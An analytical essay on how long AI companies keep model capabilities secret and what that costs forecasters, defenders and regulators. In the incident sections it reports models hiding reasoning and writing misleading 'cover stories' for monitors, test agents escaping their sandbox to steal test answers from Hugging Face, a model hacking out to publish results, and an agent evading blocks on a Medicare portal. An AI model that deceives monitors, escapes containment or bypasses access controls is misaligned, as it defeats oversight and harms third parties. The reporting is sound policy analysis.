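| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Pre-training ended around August 2022 | About 7 months | Unclear, probably 7 months at most |
| o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | Press reports in November 2023 | About 10 months | Unclear |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | Possibly only days | Months, by OpenAI's own plan |
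| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Internal use from 24 February 2026 | At least 6 weeks | 15 weeks, until a comparable model came out |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Training ended in July 2026 | 3 to 4 months | Still unreleased in early November |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | Training ended in September or October 2026 | 2 months at most | Still unreleased in early November |

The table probably misses the longest lags, because a model that nobody has revealed can't appear in it.

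The figures for GPT-4 and o1 come from Buck and Anders's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had spent six months making the model safer, so most of the wait was work on the model. That work didn't require secrecy, and OpenAI could have said in the autumn of 2022 what GPT-4 could do. Some people used the model before they knew it existed, because Microsoft had built it into its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and confirmed this only on the day of GPT-4's release.

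The starting date for o1 is much less certain. It comes from the Reuters report about the Q* project, which relied on unnamed sources. Outsiders don't know how close the system of November 2023 was to the model that OpenAI released ten months later. The earlier system may have been far less capable, in which case o1's full ability existed for less than ten months before release. But the project must have started before anyone reported on it, so the lag for the basic idea was longer than ten months.

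The dates are firmest for Mythos Preview. Its test results came out six weeks after employees began using it, though Buck and Anders round this down to a month. The public got a model of the same class, Fable 5, on 9 June, 105 days after employees began using Mythos Preview.

With the mathematical results of 2025 and 2026, by contrast, the companies announced what their models could do long before anyone else could use them. In July 2025 OpenAI reported that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary published the next month, pointed out that the public would not get the model for months, even though OpenAI had just launched GPT-5.

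According to Mills, by November 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems, and a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had tried for more than 150 years to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Other mathematicians will have to check the proof before anyone can rely on it.

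A company has good reason to announce a mathematical result quickly, because it impresses customers and investors and is of little use to an attacker. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how soon a company would reveal a dangerous ability.

### Anthropic's unreleased models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence about a company's current internal models. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic let METR see test scores for unreleased models and interview staff, but removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative.

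METR listed three recent unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also listed a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released.

Anthropic combines the results of many tests into a single score called AECI. Model 4 scored 178.6, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). Anthropic's already released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 174.5 and 172.5. Model 4's lead over Opus 5.5 was therefore about twice Opus 5.5's lead over Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 had been out for only about six weeks when METR published, so the gap had opened quickly.

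The score has no natural unit, so four points can't be translated directly into months or particular abilities. It is also based on tasks with answers that are easy to check, so a model that had become much better at choosing research questions might gain very little on it.

A second METR report published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows another disclosure lag. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The public learned of this judgement 16 weeks after 15 July.

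The public version of Anthropic's August report was more reassuring. It stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The two versions don't contradict each other, but only the private one showed how close the estimate was to two.

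### What employees told Axios

In the Axios report of 24 November, Mills's unnamed sources described a larger gap than the AECI scores suggest. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to make them safe enough to release. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

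According to the same sources, some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones. Another option under debate is to sell the models' abilities through products for business, science and mathematics, as Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* also reports. Customers would then benefit from a model without being able to test it freely. Buck and Anders had already warned that outsiders learn less about a model when a company sells it inside a finished product.

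The companies said less on the record. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

METR's findings confirm that Anthropic had stronger models than it had released, but not that those models were *far* stronger. Mills's sources may have had in mind newer models than Model 4, or abilities that the tests miss. The employees most worried about a model may also be the most willing to talk to a journalist about it.

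OpenAI had published some evidence of its own two days earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) disclosed how well the company's models predict text after pre-training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

Log-perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen before. The model gives a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word, and log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. A lower number means better predictions. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A model would get that score if it always gave the correct fragment a probability of 40%. The model that began to produce the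 groundbreaking mathematical results scored about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi, a blogger who follows AI closely, reads OpenAI's graph as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model. Zvi also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was a much better model, but most of its advantage came from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't capture here. The scores show that OpenAI has a stronger model in development, but we can't use them to work out how many months ahead it is.

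### How much a lag hides

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If time horizons double every *d* days and the public waits *L* days for each new model, then the time horizons of public models are smaller than those of unreleased ones by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*).

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%, so the actual doubling time is probably a little longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, gives a doubling time of roughly four months, or 122 days.

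The public waited 105 days for a model in the class of Mythos Preview. In that time, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles 1.18 times at the faster rate and 0.86 times at the slower one, growing by a factor of about 2.3 or 1.8. If the best public model could succeed at ten-hour tasks half the time, the company's internal model could do the same with tasks of 18 to 23 hours.

| Lag | Factor if horizons double every 89 days | Factor if they double every four months |
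|---|---|---|
| 42 days (test results for Mythos Preview) | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 105 days (a public model in its class) | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 7 months (if a company waited as long today as OpenAI did with GPT-4) | 5.3 | 3.4 |

In GPT-4's time, a seven-month delay before release meant a much smaller gap between unreleased and public models than it would in 2026. AI Frontiers cites METR's earlier estimate that time horizons doubled roughly every seven months, so a delay of that length meant a twofold gap. Anthropic's delay in 2026 was half as long, but the gap was nearly as large.

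This calculation assumes that internal models improve along the same trend as public ones, only earlier, and that the trend is steady, although actual models improve in jumps. It also assumes that the company has nothing newer in use when it releases the model. If Anthropic's employees already had a better model on 9 June, the gap that day was larger than calculated.

Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks with clear answers. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so nobody can properly check the formula against the latest models. Doubling a model's time horizon also doesn't double the danger. It may make no difference to a hospital, or it may let an attacker finish breaking into the hospital's network.

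### Delays with other causes

Some people wait longer for a model because of where they live. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but not in the European Union until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information about privacy. In 2024 Meta kept its image-interpreting models out of the European Union, saying that the rules there were too unpredictable. Regulation lengthened the access lag for Europeans but not the disclosure lag, since they could read about these products as soon as Americans could, and test results from abroad were just as useful to them.

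Securities law can also limit what companies disclose. After OpenAI published its perplexity scores, several commentators urged Anthropic to do the same. Zvi suggests that Anthropic may have been unable to because it had just sold shares to the public and was in a "quiet period", during which companies limit what they say, until 14 December. Investors might also sue over an important figure that it had left out of its share prospectus.

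This is only a guess about Anthropic's reasons. Microsoft, which has been publicly traded for decades, quickly published a score of 0.819 for one of its own models, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before further training. So a stock-market listing alone doesn't prevent this kind of disclosure, although Microsoft wasn't in a quiet period after an initial public offering.

### Is the gap growing?

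Buck's estimate that inside information is worth two and a half months of foresight is the most optimistic in this debate. It covers everything an employee learns, not only early news of what models can do, so it doesn't measure how long companies keep models secret. It also reflects how little an employee learns about other companies. The figure would probably be much larger for a legislator, who hears none of the gossip that Buck hears.

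Buck and Anders think competition keeps the gap in capabilities between unreleased and public models small. In 2022 OpenAI could keep GPT-4 to itself for seven months without much fear that a rival would overtake it. Today a company that waited that long would lose customers to competitors with newer models. Buck and Anders expect the advantage employees get from access to unreleased models to shrink further in the near future as this pressure grows.

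In 2025, both AI Frontiers and Stix and colleagues expected the gap to widen. They argued that once a model can do the work of AI researchers, its owner gains more from using it than from selling it, because it can help the company build a better model sooner, and selling it would give rivals the same help. Each new model would then increase the company's lead and its reason to keep the next one private. Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought some systems might stay internal for as long as they were in use.

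AI Frontiers cited an early example from Google, where engineers used an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data. This is weak evidence of a growing gap between unreleased and public models, because such an assistant may be useless to anyone outside Google. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about how companies were using AI internally.

Buck and Anders also expect the gap to grow if one company's models put it clearly ahead in research, and they add that gossip between companies might then stop. The two sides disagree mostly about when AI will contribute enough to research to outweigh the pressure to release.

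Events in 2026 give some support to both. Anthropic released a public model of the Mythos class within four months of first using one internally, though in April it had announced no plan to do so. The wait was much shorter than for GPT-4 or o1, as Buck and Anders would expect in a competitive market.

AI seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had gained points on AECI 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI but considered that figure very uncertain. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

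OpenAI explains its own progress differently. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's perplexity scores improved much faster in 2026, and that the company credits mainly long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly automation. The two findings don't conflict, because they concern different companies and measures, but they suggest that how much a model contributes to research may vary a good deal between companies.

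The capability gap between unreleased and public models can also widen while the lag between them shortens. If the doubling time for time horizons fell from four months to two, then with a 105-day lag, unreleased models would have time horizons 3.3 times as long as those of public models, instead of 1.8 times. A company would have to cut the lag to about 52 days to keep the ratio at 1.8. Buck and Anders similarly warn that two months of information could be worth far more once progress speeds up.

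The reasons for holding models back in 2026 also differ from those predicted a year earlier. AI Frontiers and Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep models private to stay ahead. Mills's sources described companies that wanted to release their models but couldn't make them safe enough. Outsiders can't be sure which reason matters more, and a company might easily have both. The reason would affect how long the gap lasts, because a company held back by a safety problem can release its model once the problem is solved, while a company protecting its lead has a reason to keep waiting.

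Unreleased models also affect what outsiders conclude about the speed of progress. The system card for Haiku 5.5, another Anthropic model, reported a speed-up of 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The 1.7 figure is already a large acceleration and lies well inside METR's confidence interval, so some commentators went too far when they concluded that the acceleration is visible only with the internal models included.

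Even well-connected outsiders had underestimated the change. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at METR, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. This seems to count against Buck's view that insiders know little that he doesn't. However, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x in the Opus 5.5 system card about six weeks before METR's findings. Zvi argues that people with inside information had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up, and that many outsiders had not believed them.

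## How secrecy shortens the time to forecast, prepare and make rules

When an AI model gains a dangerous ability, people outside the company have to go through several steps before they are any safer. Suppose again that Heron can break into hospital software. A hospital's managers first have to hear about the ability. Someone they trust then has to verify it, because companies exaggerate and journalists make mistakes. Next, the managers need a forecast of when criminals will have the same ability. They then have to decide whether to spend money on the problem, and only after that can they repair or replace their systems. A government that wants to make a rule goes through the same five steps, usually more slowly.

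Different secrets hold up different steps:

| Step | What developers or governments withhold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Capabilities and incidents | Anthropic's employees used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it |
| Verify | Test methods, training data, a model's full reasoning | Readers had no government account to compare with Anthropic's description of the Fable 5 bypass |
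| Forecast | Computing power, training methods, plans | Developers have given no figures for the computing behind the frontier models of 2026 |
| Decide | Evidence covered by classification or confidentiality agreements | A Tucson council member could not tell voters what she knew about Project Blue |
| Act | Details of a flaw, access to the model | The export order of June 2026 cut off partners who were using Mythos 5 for defence |

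A delay at the first step usually delays all the others, but some precautions don't depend on news about any particular model. For example, a hospital can start keeping good backups and installing updates promptly now, which would make it safer against every attacker.

### A worked timetable

Suppose Heron exists at month 0, its makers release it for sale at month 4, and an open-weight model matches it at month 8. From then on, criminals can run an equally capable model on their own machines with no safeguards. The hospital needs six months to repair its systems after it first hears about the ability. If it hears at month 1, it finishes at month 7, a month before the open-weight model appears. If it hears only when Heron goes on sale at month 4, it finishes at month 10 and is exposed for two months.

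More generally, the defence is ready in time if

*n* + *d* ≤ *r* + *w*

where *n* is the month in which outsiders learn of the capability, *d* is the number of months the defence takes, *r* is the month of release and *w* is the number of months that open-weight models need to catch up. With the numbers above, the hospital has to hear by month 2.

Learning three months earlier determines whether a defence succeeds only if the defence takes between four and seven months. One that takes four months or less succeeds even if outsiders learn at release, and one that takes more than seven fails even if they learn at month 1. Early notice still helps with the slower defences, because the hospital is exposed for three fewer months.

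Most laws take much longer than seven months. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024. A legislature therefore can't respond to Heron in time, however early it hears about it. It has to write rules for models that don't exist yet, or give a regulator the power to act quickly when they do.

### How far behind open-weight models are

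The four-month gap in the timetable is an average that Epoch AI measured from January to May 2026 using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months.

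Epoch AI used a generous standard for catching up. It resampled its test results many times to allow for chance, and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When it required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the gap grew to six months. With that gap, the hospital that hears about Heron at release finishes just in time.

For hacking, which matters most to the hospital, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October 2026. The best open-weight model on its hacking index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Lyptus Research found a similar lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

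The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, along with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on 70 short tasks. It was nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

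Z.ai published scores that make the gap look smaller. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored lower than both. Z.ai chose which results to publish, so the independent estimates are better evidence.

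These lags all exclude the time before release. Epoch AI acknowledges that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, and that it can include only models with enough public test results. Adding the 105-day wait for a public model in the class of Mythos Preview extends a four-month lag to about seven and a half months, counted from first internal use. Defenders who heard nothing before the public release would have only the last four months to prepare.

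Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train them more heavily for the public tests. This would make the true gap longer than the measured one. But criminals don't have to wait for an open-weight model if they can steal a closed one or get round its safeguards.

An average lag may also be a poor guide to the lag after the next jump in ability. When AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the increases in hacking ability were some of the largest it had observed. It warned that its figures don't predict whether open-weight developers will match those two models as quickly as they matched earlier ones.

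### How long a defence takes

The hospital's six months are an assumption, and access to a new model can shorten the work. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after Anthropic let it use Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla also credits better techniques for directing the models, so early access doesn't explain the whole increase. Still, a developer that gives defenders early access can reduce *d* as well as *n*.

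After a flaw is found and fixed, users still have to install the fix. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update slowly (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). But the fixes appear in Firefox's public code before the update reaches users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

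A few extra months of notice help organisations such as hospitals more than they help Mozilla, because a browser can update itself overnight, while a hospital may have to test each change on equipment that patients depend on. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic of open release points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. In *a year to fix security*, a post on a personal blog, jyn likewise argues that models can now find and repair flaws quickly, and that getting the repairs installed is the hard part left.

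### Forecasts that came out too slow

Legislators and slow-moving organisations have to prepare for capabilities that nobody has built yet, so they depend on forecasts. Experts have often underestimated AI progress. In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. They expected a score of about 13% by the end of June 2022, but by then Google's Minerva model had reached 50%.

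The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament from June to October 2022 with AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The specialists' median date for an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported reaching that level in July 2025. The specialists had given this about a 9% chance by then, and the superforecasters about 2%.

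Secrecy about finished models can explain only a small part of these errors. The specialists were wrong by about five years, while the longest disclosure lag whose dates are even roughly known is about ten months. For MATH, Google had almost certainly not trained Minerva when the forecasters made their predictions, so there was no finished model to hide.

The forecasters also gave too little weight to published results. Google published Minerva's score at the end of June 2022, so participants in the tournament could see that the best MATH score had risen from 7% to 50% in less than a year. The superforecasters still gave only about a 9% chance to the level models had reached by the time the Institute checked the predictions.

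Secrecy probably affected the forecasts somewhat. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 around August 2022, while the tournament was still running, and hardly anyone outside the company could take it into account. Forecasters also didn't know which research methods were working inside the companies. But if public trends alone should have led them to expect faster progress, more disclosure might not have corrected their forecasts.

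Late information harms forecasts for the next few months more than longer-range ones. If the disclosure lag is constant and models improve at a steady rate, an outsider can correct for the lag by extending the public trend. This correction fails when the pace changes. Suppose time horizons have doubled every four months, and at month 0 they begin to double every two. At month 4, an outsider who is four months behind sees only the month 0 time horizon and the old trend. She estimates that the best internal model's time horizon is twice the month 0 figure, when it is four times that figure.

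An outsider will need several more results to be confident that the pace has changed, because a single strong model could be luck. An employee can start collecting that evidence four months earlier. If the change is real, the outsider has lost those months when her old estimates are least reliable.

The tournament and the MATH forecasts cover periods of one to several years, so they can't measure this short-range effect. They also don't show how the forecasters would have done with better information. A fair test would compare predictions from a group that saw a company's internal results with predictions from a group that saw only the public ones.

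### Late detection and late disclosure

Outsiders also rely on incidents to learn which models are dangerous. They may hear about an incident late because the company was slow to detect it or slow to disclose it. A duty to report can speed up disclosure, but only of incidents the company has detected.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was mainly a case of late detection. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with their safeguards removed. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's database, which contained the test answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July.

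Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and made this public the same week. Other companies could therefore learn of the attack within days, but they had to wait longer to learn that the attackers were AI agents from a test, which mattered to any developer running similar tests.

OpenAI was much slower to disclose another incident. An unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Transformer reports that OpenAI told the public at least ten weeks later, and two months after celebrating the same model's work in mathematics. OpenAI had taken the model out of use until it could add safeguards, though no law required this. Other companies could have checked their own models for the same behaviour if they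 had known sooner.

The Australian case involved both kinds of delay. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during an internal evaluation. It got around repeated blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

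Dates in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and text messages released to parliament, make it possible to separate the delays:

| Period | Dates in 2026 | Days | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| From access until OpenAI had recorded the incident | 18 June to 12 August | 55 | Late detection |
| From OpenAI's record until its email to the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | Late disclosure |
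| From the email until the agency took the portal offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 | Handling by the government |

The documents show that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, but it may have found the breach a little earlier. In that case, detection took less than 55 days and disclosure more than 29. The company found the breach while reviewing billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. Without that review, detection might have taken much longer.

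Late detection was the larger problem, and OpenAI was not solely responsible for it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken until 10 September to notify the government, but also wanted to know why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The flaw stayed open for 89 days. If OpenAI had emailed as soon as it recorded the incident, and the agency had responded as quickly as it did, the portal would have closed 29 days earlier.

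The notice also moved slowly through the government after it arrived. OpenAI sent it to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated the incident as low impact. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September, nine days after the email. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, before anyone had formally told the government.

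Some officials wanted to delay publication too. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. The public learned of it on 24 September, Australian time. The portal had been offline for nine days by then, so attackers could no longer use the flaw and a short delay to investigate was reasonable.

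On 16 September, OpenAI had published a policy for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six incidents that did not include this one. The policy puts cases that affect another organisation on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Security is a good reason to delay telling the public about a flaw that its owner hasn't fixed, but not to delay telling the owner, who needs the information to fix it.

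OpenAI later accepted this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said it was "better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. He said the company would notify those affected immediately in future. OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so it may yet report earlier incidents.

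Albanese's government moved quickly once the public knew about the breach. In November it accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including one to consider a deadline for companies to report incidents, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. It plans legislation for 2027. If OpenAI had reported the breach on 12 August and the government had worked at the same pace, the review might have finished about a month earlier. That is a modest gain for a law due in 2027, but a month is a long time to leave a known security hole in a government website unfixed.

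### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Companies in older industries have kept quiet about risks for decades. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, examines how tobacco and energy companies withheld what they knew and how this affected regulation.

Independent researchers found strong evidence in the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1954 the American Cancer Society reported that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research, but in public they stressed uncertainty and supported research organisations that called for further study. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and from 1966 cigarette packs had to carry one line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health".

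The companies had lobbied for that single line and opposed stronger warnings, including a South Dakota proposal to put a skull and crossbones on every pack. Lawsuits eventually forced them to hand over their internal documents. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 states and territories, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

Energy companies also had early warnings. In 1968, a report for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's scientists later projected global warming, and Bommasani and colleagues cite a study that put the accuracy of those projections at 63% to 83%. A Stanford engineer warned the Institute's private task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the Institute published a booklet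 that played down climate risks.

Regulators had already noticed the dangers of both tobacco and oil. Independent doctors had published the evidence on smoking, and academic climate projections agreed with ExxonMobil's. The companies' secrecy mainly made it harder for officials to verify the risk and easier for them to put off a decision while the industry appeared to disagree with the scientists. Lobbyists would have struggled to dismiss an admission from their own company.

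These cases can't show how much of the delay came from secrecy alone. The companies also misled the public and lobbied against strict rules, and millions of people depended on their products. Governments have been slow to cut emissions even after the evidence became overwhelming. Early disclosure would probably have brought stronger rules sooner, but nobody can say by how many years.

Bommasani and colleagues say they don't assume AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies. Many AI companies have called for transparency and published frameworks describing what they will do if their models become dangerous. Executives of leading AI companies also warn publicly that the technology could be catastrophic, while tobacco executives gave no such warning about cigarettes. Outsiders know about the general danger, but they often lack facts about a particular model or incident.

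Secrecy could do more damage in AI than it did in tobacco or fossil fuels, because it can prevent outsiders from noticing a risk at all. Doctors could count deaths among smokers, and climate scientists could measure carbon dioxide, without a company's permission, but nobody outside a developer can test an unreleased model unless the developer allows it. Outsiders also have less time to recover from a late start. Bommasani and colleagues note that Americans debated seat belts for decades, and that society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

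The comparison also fails because tobacco companies could have published their research on lung cancer without helping anyone commit a crime. If Heron's makers published everything they knew about how it breaks into hospitals, criminals could use the information before the hospitals finished their repairs.

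## When openness adds risk: misuse and races between developers

Publishing information about AI has two main dangers. Criminals may misuse the information, and rival developers may use it to catch up, which leaves the leading developer less time to make its next model safe.

### Bostrom on the short run and the long run

The argument about rivals dates from when the large AI companies still published most of their research. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) thought that openness was mostly good in the short run. Ideas and software cost almost nothing to copy, so publishing them lets more people benefit. He was less sure about requiring every company to publish, because companies might spend less on research if competitors could copy the results immediately.

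He worried about the long run, when developers might build AI far more capable than people. They would then have to solve what he calls the control problem, getting such a system to do what its designers intend. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in their chips and data, so more of them will be close to the lead.

Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build, and the work can't start until the rest of the system is finished. A company with a year's lead can build it and still be first, but one with a two-month lead has to skip it or let a less careful rival overtake it. The same problem arises if the safe version runs much more slowly than the unsafe one.

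Bostrom also saw long-run benefits in openness, which makes it harder for a small group to keep the gains from AI for itself and lets outsiders help with safety. He suspected that outside help matters more for safety than for performance, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. He still thought closer competition would probably increase the risk of catastrophe, though he called his analysis tentative.

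His conclusions depended on the kind of information. He favoured sharing safety techniques, as long as this didn't give away too much else, and generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance. To prepare, governments and the public need to know what AI can do and what developers plan, but they don't need the source code. He was more cautious about publishing capabilities than safety techniques, because news of a rival's progress might make developers race harder.

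Bostrom pointed out that methods published long before AI becomes dangerous would have spread by then even if unpublished, so a developer could publish early and stop later. OpenAI did roughly this between 2015 and 2023, although competition was one of its reasons for stopping. However, a developer that keeps the option to stop can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

Bostrom had no data on how long a lead secrecy gives a developer. Later evidence suggests that a secret training method usually gives a company a lead of months rather than years. In the safety mechanism example, a few months would be enough to matter.

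### Attackers and defenders

How publication affects misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders can do more with the information. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) propose a way to assess this in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They ask whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether it has the skill and money to use it. For defenders, they also ask whether a fix exists and how quickly it can spread.

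The attackers who gain most from publication are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. A leading intelligence agency may already know what a paper contains, and a petty criminal may not understand it. Who benefits also depends on which parts are published. For example, a criminal gang would gain more from Heron's weights than from its training method.

The table compares three of their examples.

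| What a researcher publishes | Is there a fix? | How fast can it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually, often within weeks | Quickly, through automatic updates |
| A way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Yes, but it means giving up the master-key system | Slowly, because someone has to change the locks in each building |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Sometimes none, as with HIV, which still has no vaccine | Slowly, even when a vaccine exists |

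Computer security researchers have good reason to publish software flaws after giving the maker time to repair them, because attackers might well find the flaws on their own and the repair removes them completely. Neither reason applies to a virus that doctors can't vaccinate against. Knowing how to make such a virus helps an attacker a great deal but may be of little use to a doctor.

Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply copying the practices of computer security. They expected many misuses of AI to exploit ordinary human behaviour. For example, criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice. No software update can change that habit. Programs that detect fakes may help, but attackers can learn to evade them, and checking every call would be expensive and intrusive.

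They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They also rejected a common defence of publication, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasons this way, nobody holds anything back. They suggested that researchers ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

AI has since become very good at finding software flaws, the area where publication has usually helped defenders. This makes the test harder to apply to a model like Heron. If Heron finds a flaw in a hospital's scheduling program, the company can tell the program's maker, wait for the repair and then publish the flaw. But Heron can also find new flaws in almost any other program, and no single repair protects against that. So the company might have good reason to publish the flaws but keep the model's weights secret.

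The usual wait before publishing security flaws may also be too short when a model finds hundreds at once, because hospitals install patches slowly and criminals can learn from the published patches.

The case for withholding is stronger in biology. A company that finds its model can help someone make a dangerous virus would do harm by publishing the model's instructions. It could still announce that the model has this ability, so that health officials and companies that sell synthetic DNA could act on the warning. An attacker would learn much less from the warning than from the instructions.

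### GPT-2 in 2019

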